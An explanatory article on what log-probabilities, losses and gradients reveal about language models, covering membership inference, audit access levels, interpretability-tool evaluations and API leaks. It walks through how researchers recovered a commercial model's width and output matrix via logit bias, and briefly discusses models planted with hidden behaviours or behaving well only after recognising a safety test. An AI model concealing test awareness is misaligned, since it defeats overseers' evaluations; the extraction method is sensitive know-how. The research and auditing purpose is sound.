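# What Losses, Log-Probabilities and Gradients Reveal About a Language Model

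## What lies between testing a model's behaviour and reading its internals?

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot writes its replies by drawing from those probabilities one piece at a time. Researchers who want to know whether such a model is safe usually use behavioural testing or mechanistic analysis. In behavioural testing, they give the model chosen inputs and judge the text or actions it produces. In mechanistic analysis, they identify components inside the model and work out what each one computes.

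A third group of methods uses output-level statistics, which investigators compute from the probabilities a model gives to text, its errors in predicting text, and how those errors change when someone alters the model slightly. These methods do not require a theory of what the model's internal parts represent. Researchers use them for membership inference (deciding whether a given text was in the training data), for data attribution (estimating how a behaviour would change without certain training examples), for grouping inputs that a model handles alike, and for detecting that a company has swapped the model behind its service.

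### From text to probabilities

The pieces are tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, often with a space attached. Text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. In the book's example, the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes a raw score called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all of them. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The table below adds the intermediate step and the natural logarithm of each probability,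 called the log-probability.

| Next token | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 | −0.81 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 | −1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 | −1.91 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | −2.51 |

Each log-probability is the token's logit minus a number shared by all tokens, here 2.01. Log-probabilities therefore preserve every difference between logits and lose only a shift common to all of them. The full list shows almost everything the model computed at its last step, far more than the reply, which is one draw from that list.

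Users can often set a model's "temperature", a number that divides the logits before the softmax and makes sampling more or less random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that log-probabilities usually refer to a temperature of 1, so the randomness of sampling does not affect them.

### Loss and perplexity

Suppose a model reads the three-token sentence "The cat slept". It gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "cat" a probability of 0.01 after "The", and "slept" a probability of 0.1 after "The cat". Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence, 0.0002.

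The loss on a token is the negative of its log-probability. Here the three losses are 1.61, 4.61 and 2.30. They add up to 8.52, and the loss on the sentence is their average:

loss = (1.61 + 4.61 + 2.30) / 3 = 2.84 nats per token

A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and one nat corresponds to a factor of *e* in probability. Lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 17.1, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among about 17 tokens.

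More than half of the total loss comes from "cat". The average doesn't show this, so some methods keep the loss for each token. If further training doubled the probability of "cat" to 0.02 and left the other probabilities unchanged, the average loss would fall by 0.23 nats and the perplexity would fall to 13.6.

Comparing perplexities across models can be misleading because, as Jurafsky and Martin warn, perplexity depends heavily on how a model splits text into tokens. A second model might split "slept" into two tokens but give the whole word the same probability of 0.1. The total loss would still be 8.52, but dividing it by four tokens instead of three would lower the average to 2.13 and the perplexity to 8.4, even though the prediction is no better.

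Small differences in average loss also add up. A drop of 0.02 nats per token comes to 20 nats over a 1,000-token document, which means the model now gives the document a probability almost 500 million times higher. This doesn't prove that the model trained on the document, because some texts are easier to predict than others. A stock legal notice, for example, will have a low loss even in a model that has never processed that particular notice. Researchers therefore compare the model's loss with that of a reference model, which ideally trained without the text in question. Subtracting one loss from the other removes at least part of the effect of the text's predictability.

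### Weights, gradients and activations

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its outputs. (Strictly, a model's parameters are its weights and biases, but "weights" commonly covers both.) Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. In pretraining, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to lower its loss on the next token. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Modern chatbots go through several such stages, including one on instructions with good responses and one on pairs of responses labelled with the one people preferred.

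The adjustments come from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss on some text changes as each weight changes. Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient of its loss on text A is (0.5, −2). Raising the first weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.005, and raising the second by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.02. A training step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

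Gradients also let us estimate how training on one text changes the loss on another. Suppose a second text B has the gradient (1, −1). Multiplying the gradients of A and B entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.5 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 2.5. A training step on A that subtracts 0.01 times its gradient from the weights will then lower the loss on B by roughly 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025. If the sum were negative, the step would raise the loss on B. This is a first-order estimate, so it is good only for small steps. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each gradient has 405 billion entries, so much of the work on gradient methods goes into making these calculations practical.

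Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between a particular input and its output. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next. Most mechanistic analysis is an attempt to work out what they represent.

### What "output-level" does and does not mean

The term describes what someone measures (a probability, a loss, or how a loss responds to a change), not who can measure it. Some companies return log-probabilities to paying customers along with the text. That access isn't enough to calculate a gradient, because the calculation runs back through all the model's weights.

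The loss kernel makes the point well. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, start from a trained model's weights and generate many slightly altered versions, restricted to ones that still do about as well on the training data. For each version they record the loss on input *a* and the loss on input *b*. The kernel is the covariance of the two:

K(*a*, *b*) = Cov(loss on *a*, loss on *b*), taken over the altered weights

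If the versions that do worse on *a* also tend to do worse on *b*, the covariance is positive, and the researchers take this as evidence that the model processes the two inputs in similar ways. The procedure needs complete access to the weights, but it records only losses.

Susceptibilities are harder to classify. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) also perturb the weights, but they subtract the average loss over all the data from the loss on a token, then take the covariance between the result and a quantity tied to one named component, such as an attention head (a unit that carries information between positions in the text). The negative of that covariance is the component's susceptibility to the token. Doing this for every head gives a list of numbers for each token in its context. The list gives some information about where in the model a response occurs, but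 computing it doesn't require interpreting any head's activations. Both groups call their work interpretability, the study of model internals. Placing it among output-level statistics is a convention, and a reader could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

People who write about audits sort methods by the access they require. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three terms from software testing. Black-box access allows only queries, grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access covers all of the inner workings, including weights, activations and gradients. They added "outside-the-box" access for training data, code and documentation.

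The meaning of "grey-box" varies between papers. Casper and colleagues use it to include access to some activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) does too, and adds certain kinds of fine-tuning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the word for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but none of the model's internals. For output-level statistics, the useful definition is narrower and covers access to generated text and log-probabilities but not to weights.

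Black-, grey- and white-box access are nested only in the sense that anyone with a model's weights can compute its log-probabilities, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, while access to log-probabilities does not include access to the weights. The training record falls outside this nesting, because a company can publish all of a model's weights and still keep its training data secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accordingly lists the training record as a separate kind of access.

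| What the investigator needs | Question | Method | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | What does the model do when prompted like this, and how often? | Behavioural testing | Black-box |
| Log-probabilities of possible next tokens | Has the model behind this service changed? How likely is an output that no sample has shown? | Log-probability tracking; rare-output estimation | Grey-box |
| Losses on text of the investigator's choice | Does the model predict this document unusually well? | Simple membership inference | Grey-box, if the service will score supplied text |
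| The same losses, plus a reference model | Does it predict the document better than a similar model that trained without it? | Reference-based membership inference | Grey-box, plus a second model |
| Gradients | Which training examples pushed the model towards this behaviour? | Data attribution with influence functions | White-box, plus the candidate examples |
| Losses under perturbed weights | Which inputs does the model handle in the same way? | Loss kernel; susceptibilities | White-box |
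| The training record: data, their order, saved checkpoints | What was in the training data, and how would the model differ without it? | Searching the data; retraining with some of it replaced | Outside-the-box; retraining also needs weights |

The second and third rows can differ a good deal in practice, because a service that returns log-probabilities often returns only those of the few most likely tokens. If "cat" is not among them after "The", the investigator learns only that its log-probability is no higher than the lowest one on the list, and so cannot calculate the exact loss on the sentence.

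A developer can also give an outsider access to a model's weights without handing over a copy. In what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any computation on the model, including gradients and loss kernels, but cannot take its parameters away. The access in the last row is the rarest in practice, and the most informative when it exists. For the open model OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI has released training data, checkpoints and the means to reconstruct the order of the data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) could therefore rerun one stage of its training with selected documents swapped in and compare the result with the official model.

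### Scoring a yes-or-no test

Membership inference and several of the other methods give each item a score, and items that score above a chosen threshold are flagged as positive. The true-positive rate is the share of real positives that the test flags, such as the training documents it correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

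Two tests with the same AUC can be very different to use. Take four documents that were in the training data (M, for members) and four that were not (N), which makes sixteen possible pairs of one M and one N. Two tests rank the eight documents from highest score to lowest:

- Test 1: N M M M M N N N
- Test 2: M M M N N N N M

In Test 1, each member outranks three of the four non-members, so members rank higher in 12 of the 16 pairs. In Test 2, three members outrank all four non-members and the last outranks none, which also gives 12 of 16, so both tests have an AUC of 0.75. If no false positives are allowed, Test 1 identifies no members, because a non-member has the top score, while Test 2 identifies three of the four.

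*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, together with the full ROC curve. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) explains that the AUC averages over all false-positive rates, including ones so high that no one would act on the result. *ReCaLL* (2024), which proposes a membership test for language models, sets the limit at 1% because a false accusation can do much more harm than a miss.

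How low the false-positive rate must be depends on how rare the positives are. If 100 of 10,000 documents were in the training data, a test with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 50 of them and 495 of the other 9,900, so about nine in ten of the flagged documents are false positives. A test with a true-positive rate of only 10% but a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 10 training documents and about 10 others. It misses 90 of the training documents, but about half of the documents it flags are correctly identified.

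The AUC is still useful. Banaei and colleagues distinguish between testing whether one document was in the training data and testing whether a whole collection was. Testing one document requires a good true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. When testing a collection, an investigator can pool the scores of many documents, so a test that ranks members only slightly above non-members may be enough if the collection is large and there are comparable documents from outside the training data for comparison.

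## Do these statistics tell us anything that enough behavioural tests would not?

A tester who could send a model every possible prompt, and sample as many replies to each as needed, would eventually learn the model's input-output function, meaning the probability of every possible output after every possible input. Log-probabilities would add nothing, because the function already determines them. Gradients and losses under perturbed weights would add something, since two models with the same function can differ in both. Different training data could in principle produce the same function, but losses on suitable text can still be strong evidence about what the data contained.

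### Log-probabilities save samples

Suppose a model gives one particular harmful reply to a question with a probability *p* of one in a million. The chance that *n* samples all miss it is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once, the tester has to bring this down to 0.05:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3.0 million samples

Seeing the reply once gives only a rough idea of how common it is. Estimating *p* with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100 million samples.

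With log-probabilities, the tester can append the reply to the question and run the model once to get the probability of every token in the reply. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. For example, if the reply has six tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, its probability is one in a million, and sampling would take a long time to find it.

A tester who can't get log-probabilities may still be able to supply the start of a reply and let the model continue. Sampling one token at a time, each time from the correct beginning, would give the same 10% precision after about 32,000 samples. So the gain from log-probabilities depends on what else the service allows, but in every case the gain is that the tester needs fewer samples.

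Safety questions are usually about a whole class of outputs, such as any reply that explains how to make a certain poison. The probability of the class is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies in it, but a single pass through the model covers only the text the tester supplied. Checking every reply is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 possible replies of 50 tokens, and someone would also have to judge which of them belong to the class. A million wordings with a probability of one in a trillion each add up to one in a million, so a tester who checks only one wording could greatly underestimate the risk. Estimating such sums takes special methods, which a later section on rare outputs covers.

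The equivalence between sampling and log-probabilities can also fail in practice, because some services discard unlikely tokens before sampling, so no number of samples will show them. Both methods also depend on the tester trying the right prompt, and finding it may be hopeless if someone has planted a secret trigger.

### Same outputs, different gradients

The smallest example of a model with redundant weights is f(*x*) = *abx*, where *a* and *b* are the weights. Setting (*a*, *b*) to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives f(*x*) = *x*, so no behavioural test can distinguish the two versions.

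Suppose a training example has input *x* = 1 and target *y* = 2. Because this model predicts a number, we can use half the squared error, ½(*abx* − *y*)², as the loss. Its gradient is (*abx* − *y*)*bx* for *a* and (*abx* − *y*)*ax* for *b*. The training step below subtracts 0.01 times the gradient from the weights.

| | *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for *x* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
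| Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −10) |
| Weights after one step | (1.01, 1.01) | (10.001, 0.2) |
| Output after one step | 1.02 | 2.00 |

The same step barely changes the first version's output and brings the second's almost exactly to the target. The two versions' losses also differ when their weights are perturbed. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight, the output for *x* = 1 varies with a standard deviation of about 0.014 in the first version and 0.1 in the second. With this noise, the covariance between the losses on two inputs would be about 50 times larger in the second version.

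So these statistics do contain information that the input-output function lacks, and some of it matters. For example, two models that refuse equally often today could need very different amounts of fine-tuning to remove their refusals, because that depends on how each model's weights respond to training.

But the gradients are a misleading guide to which weight matters more to what the model does now. They are equally large for both weights in the first version and 100 times larger for *b* in the second, although both versions do exactly the same thing. The gradients differ only because of the parametrisation, the arbitrary choice of numbers used to write the function down.

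*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) gives the general rule. If multiplying each weight by its own positive factor never changes the loss, then this rescaling divides each entry of the gradient by the corresponding weight's factor. The rule fails if the loss also penalises large weights. A penalty on squared weights would be proportional to 2 for (1, 1) and to 100.01 for (10, 0.1), so the loss would be lower for (1, 1).

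Real language models have the same redundancy. An attention head uses two weight matrices, the query and the key, to score which tokens to draw on. The matrices affect these scores only through their product, so multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves every output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that choosing these constants can produce any ranking of the heads by gradient size, provided that none of the gradients involved is zero. In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, rescaling typically replaced two of the three heads ranked highest by gradient size.

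This can matter a great deal to anyone who acts on the ranking. Kim removed the lowest-scoring 15% of heads from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, once with the original weights and once with rescaled ones. The two lists of 22 heads differed in only four places, but one of the pruned models scored 50.92%, close to guessing, and the other scored 94.84%. That was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and Kim had chosen the rescalings. The public models Kim checked were only mildly unbalanced, and factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance them. Even so, the mildest rescalings Kim tried changed some of the rankings.

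Multiplying the size of the weights by the size of their gradient removes the problem in these cases. In the toy model, weight times gradient is −1 for both weights in both versions, and in all 66 of Kim's tests this kind of score picked the same top three heads before and after rescaling. Some statistics based on perturbed weights also avoid the problem. The local learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights around a trained model shrinks as the cutoff for "low" gets stricter. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) shows that, in theory, smooth changes of parametrisation leave the coefficient unchanged, and that a suitably adjusted estimate can pass a simple rescaling test.

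Kim's main tests are about choosing parts of a model and limiting training updates. They don't trace behaviour to training data, so they don't show that influence functions fail in the same way. But they do provide an easy way to check any gradient method by rescaling the model, confirming that its outputs are the same, and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

### Traces of the training run

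A model has no record of its training documents, so its answer to whether it trained on a certain file is a guess. Its loss on the file can be much better evidence. Suppose the file contains a random 12-digit code and each digit is one token. A model that has never trained on the code should give each correct digit a probability of about 0.1. After training on the file once, the model might give each correct digit a probability of 0.2.

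Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this, because the chance that the model reproduces the whole code is 0.2 to the power 12, or about one in 244 million. That is still 4,096 times the chance level. Since the model's probabilities for all possible codes can't add up to more than 1, at most one code in 4,096 can have a probability this high. If the code really was random, an investigator can therefore be fairly confident that it, or something derived from it, was in the training data.

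In principle our patient tester could find the same thing by sampling one digit at a time, because the loss depends only on the input-output function. The difference lies in the choice of what to measure, since nobody judging replies for harm or accuracy would have a reason to measure a model's slight preference for one meaningless number.

Loss can also reflect the order of the training data. Later training partly overwrites earlier training, so if two documents are comparable, the model may have a lower loss on the one it trained on more recently. These inferences are harder with ordinary prose, which has no known chance level, so the investigator needs a good reference model. The investigator also can't tell from a low loss whether the model trained on the article itself or on a copy from another site.

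### Shared machinery, unknown purpose

A loss kernel can provide evidence that a model relies on the same weights for two inputs, but it doesn't show what those weights compute. In the toy model, the losses on all inputs move together when we perturb *a* and *b*, because every output depends on their product. The covariance doesn't show that the model multiplies *a* and *b*. A later section compares groupings of inputs based on loss covariance with an already understood mechanism.

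Mechanistic analysis can sometimes supply the missing description of how a model reaches an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Losses might have linked the question to others about state capitals, but they would not have identified Texas as an intermediate step.

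Descriptions of a model's internals also need testing, and the tests usually rely on its behaviour. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues this for claims that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers often look for beliefs by training a small classifier to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. Friedman and Duede object that a successful classifier wouldn't show whether the model believes a statement or only accepts it, meaning that it relies on the statement for present purposes without necessarily thinking it true. A belief should change with the evidence but not with the practical stakes alone, whereas acceptance can change with the stakes. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

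Their parallel comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another, and scientists first studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish catch prey, they found that signals from prey reach a much smaller area of the fish's body. They then applied signals like these and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

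Friedman and Duede grant that work on internals is worth pursuing. Their argument is strongest where a claim uses a psychological word, because "belief" implies a pattern of behaviour across many situations. A claim that some component copies the previous token implies much less and needs less behavioural evidence. Log-probabilities could also make the tests they ask for more sensitive, by showing changes that a small number of samples can miss. If raising the stakes lowered the probability of an answer from 0.99 to 0.90, ten samples at the higher stakes would still all give that answer about a third of the time.

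### What interpretability tools added in a large test

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested whether tools that read activations help to predict behaviour. Its automated procedure, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to mostly real user prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

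The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they left out the cases in between. After they removed vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

A second AI model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also call one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answers questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in English, and is trained alongside another model trained to rebuild the activation from that description. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few labelled features. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

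| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The comparison also favoured the tools, because the predictors were not allowed to sample from Gemma. The researchers obtained the true answers by sampling, at a cost of about $1.90 per investigation in fees for the investigating model.

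The tools did change Opus's answers, but the improvements and mistakes roughly cancelled out. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. The researchers found an explicit causal statement in the natural-language descriptions for only three of 479 true claims. Some descriptions were misleading. Gemma once filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", by copying a default value from an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. This fits Šekrst and Geld's objection that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

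The tools' defenders reply that CHIVE tests them where they are least needed. A co-author, commenting on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, accepted the result as evidence against the tools but said that it doesn't test the strongest case for them. Every behaviour in the study has a cause that someone can remove by editing the prompt. But a model might refrain from serious harm because it has recognised a safety test, and not mention this. Checking that from behaviour alone would require a scenario that convinces the model it could really kill someone, which is very hard to create. In their blog post, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the result neither validates nor invalidates the use of these tools in Anthropic's safety reports, and that causal claims based on the tools are only suggestive for now.

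Other experiments give the defenders some support. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and had an AI investigator look for them. On one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, tools that read or alter activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Over all the models, though, the best tool simply generated many varied prompts, raising the rate from 35.5% to 58.0%.

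Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that the small model Qwen3-8B judged things like a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This suggests the activations contained information that the model couldn't otherwise report. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better still, so the descriptions may be most useful when no stronger model is available to read the text.

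Log-probabilities don't solve the problem of a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test. They come from the same prompts as the replies, so the probability the model gives to a harmful reply will also be misleadingly low.

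## What do log-probabilities give away about how a model is built, and who can obtain them?

A model's log-probabilities come from the last step of its calculation, and the form of that step affects them in detectable ways. Anyone who collects enough log-probabilities can work out one of the model's basic dimensions, and sometimes the number format its computers use. OpenAI and Google restricted their services after researchers showed in 2024 that the dimension could be recovered this way.

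### Why logits reveal a model's width

When a language model has processed a prompt, it ends up with a list of numbers called the final hidden vector, *h*. The length of this list, *d*, is the model's width. The model then multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix *W*, which has one row of *d* weights for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = *W* × *h*

The matrix is the same for every prompt, so only *h* changes. The width is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the 4,096 numbers in *h* determine all 32,000 logits.

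Suppose a toy model has five tokens and a width of 2. Three prompts, A, B and C, lead to the hidden vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3). To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry in the token's row by the matching entry in the hidden vector and adds the results. The row for "green" is (1, 1), so its logit after prompt A is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.

| Token | Row of *W* | Logit, A | Logit, B | Logit, C | Log-probability, A | Log-probability, B | Log-probability, C |
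|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2.52 | −1.92 | −4.12 |
| blue | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.52 | −2.92 | −1.12 |
| green | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | −0.52 | −0.92 | −1.12 |
| black | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3.52 | −0.92 | −7.12 |
| white | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 3 | −2.52 | −4.92 | −1.12 |

For every token, C's logit is twice A's logit, minus B's, because (0, 3) is twice (1, 2), minus (2, 1). The logits for any fourth prompt would also be a combination of A's and B's, since adding multiples of (1, 2) and (2, 1) can make any pair of numbers.

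The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns we can pick so that none is a linear combination of the others. If we put the logits for *n* prompts side by side in a matrix *Q*, and the hidden vectors in a matrix *H*, then *Q* = *WH*. Because *W* has only *d* columns, the rank of *Q* can't exceed *d*, however many prompts we add. An observer who knows nothing about *W* can therefore find the width *d* by adding prompts until the rank stops rising, provided that *W* and the hidden vectors use all *d* dimensions.

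Services usually return log-probabilities instead of logits. To get a prompt's log-probabilities, the same number is subtracted from all of its logits, but this number differs between prompts (3.52 for A, 3.92 for B and 4.12 for C). Twice A's log-probabilities minus B's therefore no longer gives C's, and the result is too high by the same amount, about 1, for every token. The subtracted numbers add at most one dimension, so a matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most *d* + 1. Subtracting each prompt's average log-probability removes them and brings the limit back to *d*.

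Computers round their results, so one prompt's logits are never an exact combination of the others'. Researchers therefore look at the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each independent direction. The number of sizeable values equals the model's width, and the values after those drop sharply to the level of rounding error.

### What researchers recovered from commercial models

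*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) both applied this argument to commercial models in early 2024. The services they studied returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but also had a "logit bias" setting that let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. By combining the two features, users could reconstruct the full list of log-probabilities.

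Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models. For five of them, the estimated width was within one of the correct value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of the official 768, and further analysis showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then found widths of 1,024 for its model ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all the numbers were right but asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, published an estimate of about 4,096 for that model.

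Wider models tend to have more weights, so width is a rough clue to a model's size. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the whole matrix *W* for ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, except for an unknown linear transformation. They proved that no one can recover *W* exactly from outputs alone, because a matching change to the hidden vectors can cancel a change to *W*. In principle, an attacker could use outputs to narrow the unknown transformation down to a rotation or reflection, but the researchers had no efficient way to do this. *W* is also a small part of a model, with about 131 million weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the other layers and no immediate practical consequences of learning this one.

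OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences. For example, refusing requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together would make the attack about ten times more expensive. A company could also fake a larger width by adding small random components to the last step, and Carlini and colleagues did this to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide. Withholding log-probabilities would not have been enough, because they could also reconstruct logits from logit bias alone by observing which token ranked first.

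Finlayson and colleagues found no obvious way to fix the leak without making the service less useful or drastically changing the model's architecture. They suggested that companies might prefer to leave it unfixed, since customers can use it to check which model they are getting. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) describes another leak, which depends on how computers round numbers when they add a bias.

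### Numerical precision from 20 log-probabilities

Rounding can also reveal which number format a model uses. Computers store numbers with limited precision. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, BF16 and FP16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits makes a model cheaper to run but leaves larger gaps between the values the format can represent. Between the numbers 16 and 32, for example, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, while neighbouring FP32 values are about two millionths apart.

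Suppose a BF16 model's three highest logits are 20.250, 19.500 and 17.875, and the softmax subtracts 20.813 from each. The log-probabilities are then −0.563, −1.313 and −2.938. None of these is a multiple of 0.125, but adding 20.813 to each gives three numbers that are. If the logits came from a much finer format, we could still find a shift that puts the first value on a multiple of 0.125, but each of the others would then have only about a 1 in 125 chance of matching to three decimal places. It is practically impossible for 20 log-probabilities to all match by coincidence.

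*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference) showed that searching for such a shift reliably distinguishes the four formats, using the log-probabilities from a single request. The paper reports FP32 logits in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits in OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A company can store a model's weights in one format and convert to another before the last step, so FP32 logits don't prove that the whole model runs in FP32.

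### Structure across whole prompts and continuations

The width limits the logits for a single next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) asked whether a similar limit applies to longer continuations. They built a matrix with a row for each opening text, or "history", and a block of columns for each continuation, or "future". For each pair, they give the model the history followed by the future and record the next-token logits, minus their average. A row covering every possible future would contain all the information needed to continue that history.

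This larger matrix can have a high rank even when the width is small. In the toy model, C's logits were twice A's minus B's. If we add the word "because" to all three prompts, the model computes three new hidden vectors, and linear algebra doesn't guarantee that the same relation holds among them. If every future has its own relations, the rank could rise by up to *d* with each future we add, until it reaches the number of histories.

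The researchers built these matrices for a range of open models, using up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. They kept only the 50 most likely next tokens for each future, because a complete matrix would have about ten trillion entries. The singular values followed a power law, with the *i*-th value roughly proportional to *i* to the power −α. For OLMo-7b, α was about 0.536.

If α is greater than ½, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the matrix gets, but below ½, good accuracy requires a rank that grows in proportion to the matrix. The threshold is ½ because the squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries, and a sum of terms *i* to the power −2α stays finite only if α is greater than ½. An untrained copy of the smaller OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the low rank, which appeared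 early in training.

But 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the power law held exactly and indefinitely, capturing half of the sum of squares would take a rank of several thousand, and capturing nine-tenths would take a rank in the tens of trillions. "Low rank" here means that the required rank eventually stops growing as the matrix grows, even if that rank is very large.

The relations between histories were also fairly general. Many still held when the researchers replaced the futures with randomly shuffled tokens, and different models shared many of them. The researchers could therefore generate text from a target prompt without giving the model that prompt. They wrote the prompt as a weighted combination of other histories and gave the model each of those histories, followed by the text generated so far. They then combined the resulting logits with the same weights and sampled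 the next token.

The experiment used 50 prompts from Wikipedia, with five continuations of 15 tokens for each. The results were closer to the model's real predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. Weights fitted only to the first token's logits worked well for that token and much worse for later ones, so the method depends on more than the model's width. Even when the other histories were shuffled nonsense, the method beat the alternatives and its text generally reflected information from the target prompt.

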